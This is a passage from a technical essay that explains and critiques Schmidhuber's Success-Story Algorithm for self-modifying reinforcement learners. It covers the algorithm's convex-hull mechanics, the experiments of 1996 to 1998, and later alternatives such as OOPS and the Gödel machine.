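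When points run from left to right, a left turn means the line becomes steeper, so this is the same test as in SSA.2. Both algorithms also remove the top point if the three points lie on a straight line. SSA doesn't need to sort its points, since they arrive in order of time. Andrew's monotone chain algorithm of 1979 is based on finding the lower and upper hulls separately. Toma's *Planar convex hulls (II)* presents it as an alternative to Graham's scan.

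The direction of the turn depends on the sign of

(b − a)(R(t) − R(b)) − (R(b) − R(a))(t − b).

A positive result means a left turn. For the tags at 200 and 300 in the example, the result is 100 × 20 − 30 × 100 = −1,000, so the algorithm removes the tag at 300. For the tags at 100 and 200, the result is 100 × 50 − 20 × 200 = 1,000, so the algorithm keeps the tag at 200.

SSA can safely discard the tags it removes because their points can never become corners again. Each removed point lies on or above a line between two other points, and adding more points can only push the band further out.

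The reward rate since a surviving tag is also higher than the rate since any earlier SSA call, including calls whose tags SSA has removed. SSA doesn't make all of these comparisons, but they hold because, at a corner of the lower hull, every line from an earlier point is less steep than every line to a later point.

Old tags are usually harder to remove than new ones. Suppose the learner in the example receives no more reward after t = 400. The tag at 400 fails at the next call. The tag at 200 fails at the first call at or after t = 450, and the tag at 100 survives until a call at t = 800 or later. The line from the origin to the tag at 100 has a slope of only 0.10, and the reward rate since that tag takes a long time to fall that low. This helps explain why the 1995 loop hardly ever got past the ten newest surviving programs.

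SSA pushes each tag once and removes it at most once. Wenk uses the same argument to show that the hull algorithm's scan takes time proportional to the number of points. Over the learner's whole life, SSA makes at most two comparisons per call on average, and it never restores more old values than the learner has saved. A single call can still take a long time if it undoes many blocks.

In practice, undoing takes time, and SSA.1 reads the clock again after each block. The success-story criterion still holds at the end of the call, because the last comparison uses the latest time. The tags are also still the corners of the hull if rewards are never negative and none arrives during the undoing. In that case, the present point moves right without rising, which can't make the last line steeper, so SSA removes the same tags as it would if it made all its comparisons at the final time.

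### Keeping or undoing a whole block

SSA keeps or undoes each block of changes as a whole. It can therefore keep a harmful change if the others in the block make up for it, or undo a good one if the others do too much damage. But this also lets the learner try changes that help only in combination, such as the courier's early start and her key to the depot.

In the article's other implementation, a simulated machine modifies its own policy, much as in 1995. One version starts with seven equally likely instructions, including IncProb, which raises a probability, and EndSelfMod, which closes a block. After the first change, the machine is equally likely to draw EndSelfMod or another IncProb next, if one ignores the other five instructions. At the start, a block therefore contains two IncProb instructions on average.

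SSA also has to undo blocks in order, starting with the newest. Suppose that one block raises a probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and a later block raises it to 0.28. SSA saves the old value with each block, so it saves 0.10 with the first and 0.20 with the second. It can undo the second block by restoring 0.20. It can't undo only the first, because restoring 0.10 would wipe out the second change too. A bad block therefore stays in place as long as the newer blocks pass the test.

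The same order applies within a block. If the learner changes one probability several times in a block, SSA restores the oldest value last, so that value is the one that remains. An implementation could therefore save memory by copying each component only once per block.

### When SSA calls happen

Calling the algorithm too early undoes changes that haven't had time to bring in a reward, and calling it too late leaves harmful changes in place. Since the learner doesn't know how long rewards will take to arrive, Schmidhuber and colleagues see no good way to set the timing in advance. They let the policy influence it instead.

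In the self-modifying machine, EndSelfMod starts a countdown if the machine has made at least one change since the last SSA call. The instruction's argument determines how many more non-zero rewards, including negative ones, must arrive before the next call. IncProb has no effect during the countdown, so the policy stays fixed while the rewards come in, a protection the 1995 machine lacked. Under this rule, the courier would revise her notebook and then leave it alone until she had received, say, five more fees.

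Counting rewards has another advantage over running the test at arbitrary times. Suppose that 10 units of reward arrive every 100 steps whatever the learner does, so no change can help. If an SSA call comes at t = 190, just before the next reward, its tag records a total of only 10. At every call from t = 200 onwards, the rate since this tag is higher than the lifetime average, so SSA never undoes the useless block that follows the tag. If every call comes right after a reward, the lifetime average is exactly 0.10 each time, so every comparison is a tie and SSA undoes the block.

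The countdown can also keep a harmful block in place. If a block stops the machine from earning rewards, the countdown stalls, and SSA can't undo the block until the machine comes across enough rewards by chance. As in 1995, a minimum probability keeps every instruction possible, but the wait may be very long.

The clock for a block now starts at the previous SSA call, rather than at the block's first change as in 1995. So if the machine waits a long time before making its next change, the block gets the credit or blame for rewards that came before any of its changes.

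In *A Computer Scientist's View*, Schmidhuber describes a version that closes this gap. The policy has special instructions for starting and ending a period of self-modification. Each start triggers an SSA call, so the learner tests its old changes before making new ones, and the clock for the new block starts then. But if the policy no longer starts such periods, the tests stop and the existing changes remain.

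Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that SSA looks greedy, because it always keeps the policy with the best record so far. They reply that the learner can learn how greedy to be, since its policy can bring an SSA call forward or put it off. Schmidhuber went further in 2011, writing that the algorithm automatically learns to extend its evaluations until the reward statistics are reliable. Nothing in the pseudocode measures reliability. A change that makes the learner wait longer has to pass the same test as any other change, but it can also postpone that test. The 1997 article provides little evidence that a learner can find the right waiting time. In the experiment where the self-modifying machine had to learn a series of arithmetical functions, Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed the countdown at five rewards, so the policy could only decide when to start it.

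## The experiments of 1996 to 1998 and their results

After the single-life experiments of 1995, Schmidhuber and his colleagues tried SSA on a maze with several goals, a series of arithmetic functions, a pair of agents that open doors for each other, and a pursuit game. Only the maze study compared the same learner with and without SSA. The learner used an adaptive form of Levin search, which Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996) introduced in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA* for decision problems in partially observable environments. They combined it with SSA, which they still called EIRA. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave detailed results in their 1997 journal article.

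### Levin search

Levin search tries out programs until one of them solves a given problem. The probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, and the search gives each program running time in proportion to this probability. It works in phases numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In phase N, it runs every program q whose probability D(q) is at least 1/N, and stops it after

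D(q) · N / c

steps, where c is a constant. Schmidhuber and colleagues set c to 0.005. In phase 16, a program with a probability of 1/16 therefore gets 200 steps and one with a probability of 1/4 gets 800. In phase 32, both get twice as long, and less probable programs get their first run. A program in an endless loop can't hold up the search, because its time runs out.

This schedule limits the search time. Suppose a solution has probability D and needs t steps, where t is at least 1/c. The search finds it no later than the first phase in which N is at least ct/D, so N is less than 2ct/D. If the probabilities of all programs sum to at most 1, phase N takes at most N/c steps, and all phases up to N together take less than twice that. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4t/D steps.

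The factor 4/D depends on how probable the solution is, not on the size of the problem. Apart from this factor, Levin search is as fast as the best possible method for a broad class of problems. But the factor can be very large, about 15 million for a four-instruction program that the search found in the experiment below.

Schmidhuber and colleagues first ran plain Levin search, without SSA, in a maze of 39 by 38 fields, 952 of them free. Programs are built from nine kinds of instruction. Eight move the agent forward until it meets some condition, such as a wall in front or an opening on the left, and most then turn it. The ninth, Jump, makes the program repeat a section a given number of times. The agent can sense only whether the fields in front of it, to its left and to its right are free. If it hits a wall, the program ends. Each new program begins with the agent back at the start, so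 this environment has restarts, although the clock keeps running.

The shortest route through the maze takes 127 steps but has a short description: go forward to the fifth opening on the left, turn left, and do all of this six times. Levin search found a program for this route after 97.4 million steps. In five runs, random search and two versions of Q-learning with limited inputs never reached the goal within a billion steps. A Q-learner that received its exact position needed about 695,000 steps on average, so the limited inputs made the task far harder for Q-learning.

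However, only Levin search could use Jump, and the route suits a program with loops. The comparison shows that a search through programs can find such a route where methods that choose one instruction at a time fail. The results would probably differ in a maze without a short description.

### Testing the changes of an adaptive search

Plain Levin search starts every new problem with the same probabilities. Adaptive Levin search (ALS) changes them after each success. It uses the rule with the learning rate γ to raise the probability of each instruction in the successful program, and does the same for the two arguments of Jump.

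When a search ends, the learner calls SSA and then applies the rule. Each block therefore consists of one adjustment. The policy doesn't influence when SSA runs, and the learner can't change the rule, so the study tests SSA as a check on a fixed learning method, not on a program that rewrites its own way of learning.

The task takes place in a maze of 23 by 23 fields with seven goals, each further from the start than the one before. The learner's life has 40 epochs. In each of the first ten, it has to find goals 1 to 4 in order. Goal 5 is added after epoch 10, goal 6 after epoch 20 and goal 7 after epoch 30. The reward for reaching a goal is 1 divided by the length of the path. Over its life, the learner finds a goal 220 times and makes 220 adjustments.

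In one version of the experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues reset all probabilities to their starting values whenever the set of goals changed. In the other, the learner kept its current probabilities. The table gives the results in thousands of steps, counting forward moves and turns. "New sets" means the four epochs in which the learner met a set of goals for the first time, and "final epochs" means the last epoch for each set.

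| Learner | Resets | Best γ | Whole life | New sets | Final epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS | Yes | 0.32 | 1,670 | 1,600 | 6.9 |
| ALS with SSA | Yes | 0.45 | 1,050 | 984 | 6.2 |
| ALS | No | 0.05 | 1,820 | 980 | 29.7 |
| ALS with SSA | No | 0.20 | 873 | 671 | 9.9 |

SSA reduced the total by 37% with resets and by 52% without them. The learner with SSA and no resets needed about half as many steps as plain ALS with resets, although the resets came exactly when the task changed.

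Most of the improvement over plain Levin search still came from ALS. Plain Levin search needed 27.8 million steps to find all seven goals once. ALS with resets needed 650,000 in the first epoch with seven goals, about 43 times fewer. SSA reduced this to 405,000, a further factor of 1.6.

In the version without resets, ALS took 13,000, 487,000, 192,000 and 289,000 steps on the four new sets. With SSA, it took 11,500, 345,000, 85,000 and 230,000, which is a speed-up of 13%, 41%, 126% and 26%. The article's text gives the range as 13 to 26%, which may be a misprint for 13 to 126%.

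With resets, almost all of the saving came in the epochs with new sets. Without resets, about two thirds of it came in the epochs between the first and the last for each set, when the learner had already found all the goals at least once. The learning rates probably explain this. Without SSA or resets, ALS did best with a γ of 0.05, since larger adjustments tied it too closely to the old goals. Ten successes in a row raise an instruction's probability from 1/9 to 0.47 at that rate, and to 0.90 at the γ of 0.20 that worked best with SSA. SSA allowed larger adjustments because it could later undo the ones that hindered learning.

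### How undoing goal 5 helped with goal 6

The largest speed-up came when goal 6 joined the set. The simplest program for goal 5 is:

```
1  Step forward until blocked, then turn left
2  Jump (1, 11): go back to 1, eleven times
3  Step forward until blocked, then turn right
4  Step forward until blocked, then turn right
```

The simplest program for goal 6 has the same first three instructions, but the fourth is Jump (3, 3), which repeats instruction 3 three more times. A learner that has practised goal 5 is unlikely to choose this Jump, because each time it adjusts its probabilities after using the program above, it multiplies the probability of Jump at position 4 by 1 − γ. If γ is 0.20, ten such adjustments reduce that probability from 0.11 to about 0.01. The learner must also choose both of Jump's arguments correctly.

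Goal 5 has another solution, in which the fourth instruction is Jump (3, 1). This program is slightly more complex but makes a better starting point for goal 6, because only the number of repetitions has to change. Neither Levin search nor ALS accounts for this, since both favour whichever program solves the current problem with the least searching.

According to Schmidhuber and colleagues, SSA corrected the mistake while the learner was looking for goal 6. The long search brought too little reward, so the reward rate since the recent adjustments fell, and SSA undid those adjustments until the success-story criterion held again. Jump then became more likely, and the learner found goal 6 sooner. In the published pseudocode, however, the learner calls SSA only at the end of a search. Unless the experiment included extra calls, a search must therefore have reached its time limit without success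 before SSA could make this correction.

SSA was less helpful with goal 5 itself. After ten epochs on goals 1 to 4, the learner with SSA and no resets needed 345,000 steps to find the first five goals, compared with 237,000 with a reset. The changes that survived the test had made goal 5 harder to find than with the original probabilities.

The learner without resets also ended up with slower solutions. In the final epochs it needed 9,900 steps in all, compared with 6,200 with resets. Schmidhuber and colleagues blame "evolutionary ballast" from earlier solutions, which helped the learner find an acceptable program quickly but made it less likely to find the best one.

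### How strong is the evidence from the maze?

Schmidhuber and colleagues tried 95 learning rates between 0.01 and 0.95 and reported results for the rate that gave each method its lowest total. This seems fair except that they also added random noise of up to 0.05 to the learning rate for the learners with SSA, but not for plain ALS. They did this because noise slightly improved results with SSA and worsened results without it. If luck affects the totals, choosing the best of 95 also favours lucky runs, and noise increases the effect of luck. The article doesn't say how many simulations produced the totals or how much the results varied.

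With SSA, the learner also solved all the tasks within 100 million steps at every learning rate they tried. Without SSA or resets, it did well only at small rates, and at many of the larger ones it failed to find many of the goals. Someone who doesn't know the right learning rate in advance would benefit more from SSA's reliability across rates than from a 52% saving at the best rate.

The number of surviving changes is weaker evidence about SSA than it seems, because it is compared with the number of changes made by a different learner with a different learning rate. Without resets, 63 changes remained at the end of the learner's life with SSA, whereas plain ALS had made 996. With resets, the numbers were 61 and 377. Schmidhuber and colleagues divide the first number in each pair by the second and conclude that SSA keeps only about 6% and 16% of all changes, and that the rest were "unworthy".

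The order of the goals also affects which changes survive. Each epoch runs from the nearest goal to the furthest. As long as later goals take more searching, they bring less reward after a longer time, so the reward rate falls from each goal to the next. An adjustment made after goal 3 is first tested after the search for goal 4, and fails. An adjustment made after the last goal of an epoch is first tested after goal 1 of the next epoch, when the rate is high. The graph of total reward bends downwards during each epoch, so no tag inside the epoch can remain a corner of the convex hull. At most one block per epoch can therefore survive, even if all the adjustments are harmless.

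The results therefore show only that SSA made ALS faster and much less sensitive to its learning rate on this series of tasks. A simpler safeguard might have done the same, such as moving all probabilities partway back to their starting values whenever a search takes unusually long. The article doesn't compare SSA with such a safeguard.

### From x + y to (x + y − z)⁸

In the article's other main experiment, the learner is the self-modifying machine with seven instructions. It has to learn five functions, one after the other:

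- x + y
- x + y − z
- (x + y − z)²
- (x + y − z)⁴
- (x + y − z)⁸

In each trial, the experimenters put random numbers for x, y and z into work cells 0, 1 and 2. The trial ends with a reward of 1 as soon as cell 6 contains the function's value to within 0.0001. At first every trial uses x + y. Whenever the machine's reward rate has risen by more than a set amount over the last two trials, the next function becomes one percentage point more likely, until it has completely replaced the current one.

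After about 940 million instructions, or 100 million trials, the machine could compute the last function "almost perfectly". Its most probable program was:

```
Sub (2, 1, 6)    cell 6 = z − y
Sub (0, 6, 6)    cell 6 = x − (z − y) = x + y − z
Mul (6, 6, 6)    cell 6 = (x + y − z)²
Mul (6, 6, 6)    cell 6 = (x + y − z)⁴
Mul (6, 6, 6)    cell 6 = (x + y − z)⁸
JumpHome         back to the first program cell
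```

Most of the probabilities had reached 0.994, the highest possible value when each cell has seven possible numbers and none can have a probability below 0.001. The reported probabilities for the five calculating instructions multiply to about 0.73, so the machine would get the right answer on roughly three out of four passes through the program. After a mistake, it can try again within the same trial.

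Schmidhuber and colleagues estimate that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution for the last function. The five instructions and their arguments occupy 20 cells, each with seven possible numbers, which gives 7²⁰ or about 8 × 10¹⁶ combinations, close to their estimate. The machine needed 10⁸ trials, which they describe as a speed-up of about a billion.

But the random search in this comparison has to find the last function straight away, while the machine gets a series of easier ones first. With this series, each new function requires only one more instruction: Add (0, 1, 6) for x + y, then Sub (6, 2, 6), then three multiplications. One instruction with three arguments has 7⁴ = 2,401 possible forms. A random search that kept the solution to each function and looked for the next instruction to add would need about 2,401 attempts for each of the five functions, or about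 12,000. That search has what to keep and where to add to it built in, while the machine had to learn both. Even so, the series of tasks can account for the whole factor of a billion, so the speed-up doesn't measure the contribution of SSA or self-modification.

By the end, the machine had made about 500,000 changes to its policy, but only about 200 of them, or one in 2,500, were still valid. The number on the stack rose and fell during the run. Schmidhuber and colleagues explain that SSA kept old changes that were still useful for a new function and removed those that suited only the earlier ones. The figure of 200 is surprisingly low, because the final program depends on 21 strongly altered lists of probabilities. With increases of 15% at a time, raising a probability from 1/7 to about 0.85 takes at least 13 changes, so the 21 lists would need more than 270. Some stack entries may therefore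 represent several changes.

The experiment also gives a hint of learning to learn. The machine soon began to use IncProb much more often, then used it much less towards the end of its life. Schmidhuber and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the machine had learned there was not much left to learn. They add that their graph gives only "a vague idea" of what was going on.

The decline has a simpler explanation. Once the machine has learned the program above, it spends most of its time on those six instructions, none of which is IncProb, and JumpHome takes it back to the beginning. IncProb can then occur only when the machine departs from the program. Any learner that mastered the task in this way would use IncProb less, whether or not using it less was useful in itself. The early rise is more interesting, because a machine that changes itself more often may learn faster. The article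 doesn't test this by comparing the machine with one that draws IncProb at a fixed rate. It also doesn't include a run without SSA.

### Two agents, two keys and two doors

*Simple principles of metalearning* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1996) describes the next experiment, in which two learners, agents A and B, share a space of 600 by 500 pixels with obstacles. Agent A has to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then goes through the door, finds a second key and opens another door, which clears the way to the goal. Neither agent receives a reward until one of them touches the goal. That agent then receives 5 and the other receives 3, so they have a reason both to cooperate and to compete.

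Each agent modifies its own policy. It can move forward, turn, and check up to 50 pixels ahead for obstacles, its own key, the matching door or the goal. The position of the instruction pointer serves as memory, as in the earlier machines.

At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 instruction cycles. After 130,000 trials, or about a billion cycles, the average trial was 60 times shorter, or about 5,000 cycles. This result is the mean of four simulations. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that several versions of Q-learning failed to solve the task.

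The improvement is large, and four simulations give stronger evidence than one. The factor of 60 compares the trained agents with the same agents at the start, when they chose instructions at random, so it doesn't separate SSA's contribution from that of the instructions. Some instructions are very helpful, since a single one can turn an agent relative to its key, its door or the goal. An agent might finish much sooner just by using these instructions more often and wasting less time on others. The failure of Q-learning shows that the task isn't trivial, but it doesn't isolate the effect of SSA, because Q-learning also differs from the agents in many other ways.

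A second learner also makes the test less reliable. If agent B gets better at finding its key, agent A's reward rate goes up too. SSA then counts the improvement in favor of A's recent changes, even if they were useless or slightly harmful. Likewise, SSA may undo a good change in A because B has just made a bad one. The results show that the agents can still learn to cooperate, but a change's survival is weaker evidence of its value than it would be with a single learner.

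### Learning against each other

The problem is more serious in games, where one learner's progress makes the task harder for the others. In *Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and Schmidhuber (1996) studied three agents that chase each other. Each agent is both predator and prey, receiving a reward of 1 for catching its prey and −1 when its predator catches it. In *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies*, Zhao and Schmidhuber (1998) studied the game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.

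Schmidhuber and colleagues report that the stacks of all three agents in the pursuit game tended to keep growing. This seems impossible, because the success-story criterion requires the reward rates of all three to have gone up. Their explanation is that each agent collects a lot of negative reward during its life and then finds changes that reduce its losses, as the agents discover better ways of pursuing and escaping.

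This explanation can't be complete. Every catch gives one agent a reward of 1 and another a reward of −1, so the three agents' totals always add up to zero. All three may become more skilful, but their reward rates can't all go up between the same two periods.

All three agents can still have surviving changes, because each has its own tags, set at different times. Suppose A has one bad spell, then B, then C, and each later recovers to a total reward of zero. A's reward rate since the end of its bad spell is positive, while its lifetime average is zero, so a tag set at the end of the bad spell passes the test. The same is true of B and C. Each agent then has a success story, although none has gained any reward overall.

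Growing stacks therefore don't prove that the agents became better at the game, since fluctuating results can also produce surviving tags. Matches between agents with late policies and agents with early ones could test whether they improved, but the summary in the journal article doesn't mention any.

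## What the test guarantees, and what a proof would add

The learners in the 1990s experiments finished with a series of surviving changes, and the average reward rate since each change was higher than the rate since the change before it. SSA produces such a record for any learner in any environment, so the record alone is weak evidence that the learner has improved.

### The exact guarantee

At the end of every SSA call, the success-story criterion holds. The reward rate since each surviving tag is higher than the rate since every older surviving tag, and the rate since the oldest is higher than the lifetime average. In 1995, Schmidhuber wrote of the first version that "the nature of the environment does not matter". The criterion holds even if the learner's input leaves out relevant facts about its situation, whereas the convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes that the input includes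 them all.

The guarantee is this general because SSA enforces it by deletion. If you cross numbers off a list until the rest are in rising order, you will always succeed, because an empty list is in order too. SSA does the same with tags, so in the worst case the success story is, as Schmidhuber and colleagues put it, "an empty one". A learner that never changes its policy also meets the criterion.

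An environment is "unfriendly" if reward constantly decreases no matter what the learner does. In such an environment, SSA undoes each block of changes at the next call, even one that slowed the decline, because it compares the present with the past, not with what would have happened without the change.

### What doesn't follow

A block can survive the test without having caused the higher reward rate. If parcel prices rise after the courier last revised her notebook, the test counts the rise in favor of that revision.

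A change that survives the test may also stop helping later. The algorithm assumes that surviving changes will remain useful, and the only evidence for this is the record so far. Schmidhuber and colleagues write that "no bias shift is safe forever", where a bias shift is a change to the policy. They expect that in many regular environments useful changes will become almost certain to survive, but they give no proof or figures.

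Reward need not rise from one interval to the next either. In the earlier worked example, the learner received 30 units between t = 200 and t = 300 but only 20 in the next 100 steps. SSA removed the tag at 300, and the criterion then held even though reward had just fallen by a third.

Meeting the criterion also doesn't show that the learner has found the best policy. The test compares only rates the learner has actually had, so policies it has never tried don't affect the result. If the courier's earnings have risen from 10 to 12 euros an hour, she has a success story, even if another way of working would bring in 20.

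The criterion also doesn't guarantee how fast a learner improves. A learner may have only one surviving change after a billion steps. Schmidhuber and colleagues say the speed depends heavily on the environment and the learner's initial instructions. They add that, in general environments, no other method can guarantee steadily rising reward or the best policy either.

### "It cannot help getting better"

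Schmidhuber and colleagues nevertheless make a stronger claim in their 1997 article. They assume that the environment, the learner's internal state and its instructions allow changes that raise the reward rate in the long term, and that no instruction's probability can fall to zero. The learner will then change its policy from time to time and keep the changes that are consistent with the criterion, and "in this sense", they write, "it cannot help getting better."

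The argument requires the learner to come across a good change. If every instruction has a minimum probability, a learner that lives forever will eventually do this as long as the opportunity remains, but a finite life may be too short. In the experiment with the five arithmetical functions, the minimum was 0.001. A change to the policy required the instruction IncProb and three arguments. If all four had only the minimum probability, the chance of drawing them would be one in a trillion per attempt. The machine executed about 940 million instructions, so its chance of drawing this change even once would have been about one in a thousand.

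The opportunity may also disappear. If the courier tries a rule that involves selling her bicycle, SSA can restore the old page of her notebook but not the bicycle. She may never earn as much again, even though many good changes were available to her at the start. The first assumption must therefore hold in every situation the learner gets into, including the one it starts in.

The learner must then keep the good change, but SSA undoes it if the benefit arrives after the test or if a harmful change in the same block outweighs it. SSA also keeps a harmful change if reward happens to rise after it.

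If the learner's life never ends and improvements stay within reach, the learner never stops trying out changes, and at the end of each SSA call, reward has come in faster since each surviving change than before it. The policy improves only if the changes followed by faster reward are usually the ones that help.

### Two ways for a harmful change to survive

SSA can keep a harmful change if it shares a block with a helpful one. Suppose a learner receives 1 unit of reward per step and makes two changes in the same block. One lowers its reward by 0.5 per step and the other raises it by 1.0. The learner now receives 1.5 per step, so the block passes the test and SSA keeps both changes. With only the helpful change, it would receive 2.0.

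The record contains only the sum of the two effects, +0.5. The same record would result from two changes that each add 0.25, or from one that adds 10 and one that subtracts 9.5. Shorter blocks less often mix helpful and harmful changes, but they also give the learner fewer chances to discover changes that help only in combination.

A harmful change can also survive because of later successes. Suppose that SSA calls come every 100 steps and undoing takes no time. The learner receives 1 unit per step until the first call at t = 100, then makes change A, which reduces this to 0.5. Before the next call, it also receives a windfall of 100 units that has nothing to do with A. Its total at t = 200 is 250, the rate since t = 100 is 1.5, and A passes. What happens to A now depends on the learner's next change, B:

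| Change B | Reward per step after t = 200 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | SSA undoes A at t = 300 |
| Adds 1.5 | 2.0 | SSA keeps B, and A stays at least as long as B |
| Adds 0.8 | 1.3 | SSA undoes B at t = 300 and A at t = 500 |

In the second case, the learner would receive 2.5 per step without A. SSA doesn't test A again until it has undone B, but A would pass an earlier test anyway. The reward rate since A includes everything the learner has received since B, and it is above the lifetime average as long as the surviving rates are in rising order. The problem is therefore the measure, which credits A with all the reward since A was made.

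That measure also protects the courier's rule about asking other couriers for their routes, a rule that helps only through later changes. But the reward record looks the same whether an old change made the later successes possible or did damage that they made up for.

In the third case, SSA undoes a helpful change and keeps a harmful one for another 200 steps. The windfall raised the rate that B had to beat.

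The test becomes less likely to undo an old change as more successful changes are stacked on top of it, even if the old change was a mistake. In 1995, Schmidhuber took the stability of the oldest changes as empirical support for his circular stack, which would eventually leave the test unable to undo them, including any mistakes among them.

### Schmidhuber's replies in 1995

Schmidhuber anticipated much of this in the twenty comments that follow his description of the 1995 machine. He imagines a "god-like" observer who knows that a change is useless or harmful even though the machine counts it as useful. He argues that this is no catastrophe, because the machine will usually have made this mistake when later, truly useful changes more than made up for the bad one. The machine can also reverse the mistake by making new changes. In the second case above, a new change that cancelled A would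 raise reward from 2.0 to 2.5 per step and pass the test.

The reply is right that the damage is limited in one sense, because as long as A survives, the learner has on average received more reward per step since A than before it. But it still receives 0.5 less per step than it could, and nothing in the record identifies A as the change to reverse. The learner has to find the repair the same way it finds any other improvement.

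Schmidhuber answers the objection that the machine never learns the true reason for an improvement by saying that a learner without complete knowledge of its environment has to rely on past experience. This is true of every learner, but some ways of using experience are more informative than others. The courier could toss a coin each morning to choose between her old rules and her new ones. After a few weeks, she could compare the two sets of days, and a rise in parcel prices would affect both about equally. SSA makes no such comparison. A self-modifying policy could in principle learn to make one, but none of the experiments shows a policy doing so.

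Undoing a change can't reverse damage in the outside world. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine may learn its own ways of repairing such damage, and will keep them as long as they seem to bring more reward. The courier might learn to offer a discount to customers she has annoyed. This works for reversible damage, but it won't help if the damage leaves her unable to work.

Schmidhuber considers it misleading to ask what happens when the task changes, because the machine has only one task, to collect reward. If its reward rate falls, it can't determine whether the world has changed or its own earlier actions are to blame. Either way, the loop undoes policy changes, most recent first, until the policy reflects what is useful for both the old task and the new one.

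However, the loop undoes changes from newest to oldest, regardless of how useful they are. It would therefore undo a recent change that suits both tasks before an old one that suits only the first. The remaining policy may also fit the new task badly, as it did in the maze experiment when goal 5 was added to the first four.

Schmidhuber notes that one can always construct "cruel" environments in which experience is useless for the future, and that almost all conceivable environments are like this. No learning method works in them. He recommends his own for environments in which some things repeat themselves, the tasks have regularities, and the learner's experiments don't make its earlier knowledge worthless. But harmful changes can survive even in very regular environments. The example with A and B contains only one irregular event, and the mixed block of −0.5 and +1.0 contains none.

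### Keeping solutions instead of adjustments

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes a method, OOPS, that largely avoids the question of whether a change has helped. OOPS extends Levin search to a series of tasks. It stores only programs that have solved tasks and never alters them.

Suppose that OOPS has found a program that solves the first n tasks. It "freezes" this program in memory that later programs can read but not change. A later program can run the frozen one as a subroutine, or copy it and edit the copy. For the next task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches:

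- The first search adds instructions to the end of the newest frozen program and tests the result on the new task only. It doesn't have to repeat the old tasks, because the frozen part already solves them without reaching the added instructions.
- The second search starts new programs from scratch and tests them on all the tasks so far.

The adaptive Levin search (ALS) of 1997 stored its experience by adjusting probabilities, whereas OOPS freezes programs. Schmidhuber has since called these adjustments "rather arbitrary" and warned that they can slow later searches by an unknown amount. Freezing a program doesn't lower the probability of any program that could already run, so OOPS has no such adjustments for SSA to undo.

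If a program with probability P solves the current tasks in k steps, OOPS needs at most about 8k/P steps to find a solution. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, which come from dividing the time between two searches, repeatedly doubling the time limit, and resetting the memory after each attempt. Schmidhuber notes that his earlier self-improving programs, including those with SSA, generally lack a speed guarantee like this.

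He tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. Within a week on a personal computer, OOPS solved the puzzle with at most three disks.

Schmidhuber then had it start with a series of easier tasks, writing n ones followed by n twos. After about 0.3 days, it had found a short recursive program, one that calls itself, which worked for every n up to 30. After about three days in total, it found a program that solved the puzzle for up to three disks and turned out to work for any number. This program began by raising the probabilities of the instructions in the frozen program for ones and twos, including those for defining and calling a recursive procedure.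 The whole run took four days.

Because the attempt without the easier tasks failed, this is fairly good evidence that one solution helped with another, although it is only one example. Schmidhuber also says he built in substantial prior knowledge, for instance by making the instructions specific to each task easier to call from the start.

OOPS doesn't replace SSA, because it needs things that SSA was designed to do without: tasks supplied in a helpful order, a quick test of whether a program has solved them, and an environment that allows restarts. Without restarts, Schmidhuber writes, the method loses its theoretical foundation. Schmidhuber (2003) points out in *Gödel Machines* that if a learner has only one life, testing the value of a behaviour could in principle take all of it, so the learner could test only one behaviour.

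### Proof before change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, is a theoretical design for a learner that changes itself. The machine searches for proofs about its own future instead of testing every change, and it rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the environment and may be any existing learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, its rewards and costs, and whatever its designers know about the environment. A utility function u defines the machine's goal, typically the expected total reward from now until the end of its lifetime.

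The proof searcher looks for a rewriting program, called switchprog, together with a proof that running it at a certain time t₁ is better than not running it:

u(run switchprog at t₁) > u(don't run it at t₁).

If the machine doesn't run switchprog, it keeps running its current software and looking for other rewrites. Once it finds a proof, it runs switchprog, which can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

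Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine whose initial learning method has an extremely long set-up phase. If the axioms imply that pressing a lever brings a reward every time, a short proof can show that the machine should abandon the set-up and start pressing. The proof only has to establish which choice has the higher utility, without calculating the exact utility of either.

His main theorem is that, if the axioms are consistent, every such rewrite is "globally optimal", meaning that running switchprog now has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find something else. This is because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes all the rewrites the searcher would find later. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine becomes the best possible program, because the comparison leaves out rewrites that are too hard for its searcher to find.

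The mixed block shows what the proof requirement adds. Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and has found a rewrite that contains both the harmful and the helpful change, for a net gain of 0.5 per step. Its searcher would need another 200 steps to find the helpful change alone, which adds 1.0 per step. If the mixed rewrite also deletes the searcher, rewriting now gains 500 units, while waiting gains 800. Rewriting now is worse, so the machine can't prove from true axioms that it is better. If the rewrite keeps the searcher, the machine can remove the harmful part after the same 200 steps. Rewriting now then gains 100 + 800 = 900 units, which is better than waiting. The machine may therefore accept a harmful change for a while, but the proof must account for everything that follows from accepting it.

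SSA would measure only the increase in reward after the block. The Gödel machine compares two possible futures that start from the same situation, so a windfall that occurs in both can't make a useless rewrite look good. It also compares them before making the change. With suitable axioms, the courier would know before selling her bicycle that the sale would be a mistake.

The proof requirement also removes the need for a part that can never change. Schmidhuber considered such a part essential in 1993, and SSA is one. A Gödel machine may replace its proof searcher, its axioms and even its utility function, but only if it first proves that the replacement is better according to the current utility function.

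### What the proof costs

SSA needs only a clock, the total reward and the old values on its stack. The Gödel machine needs a formal description of itself and its environment, and its proofs are only as reliable as that description. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If the lever stops giving reward after a hundred presses, the machine in the example will have proved that a harmful rewrite is useful.

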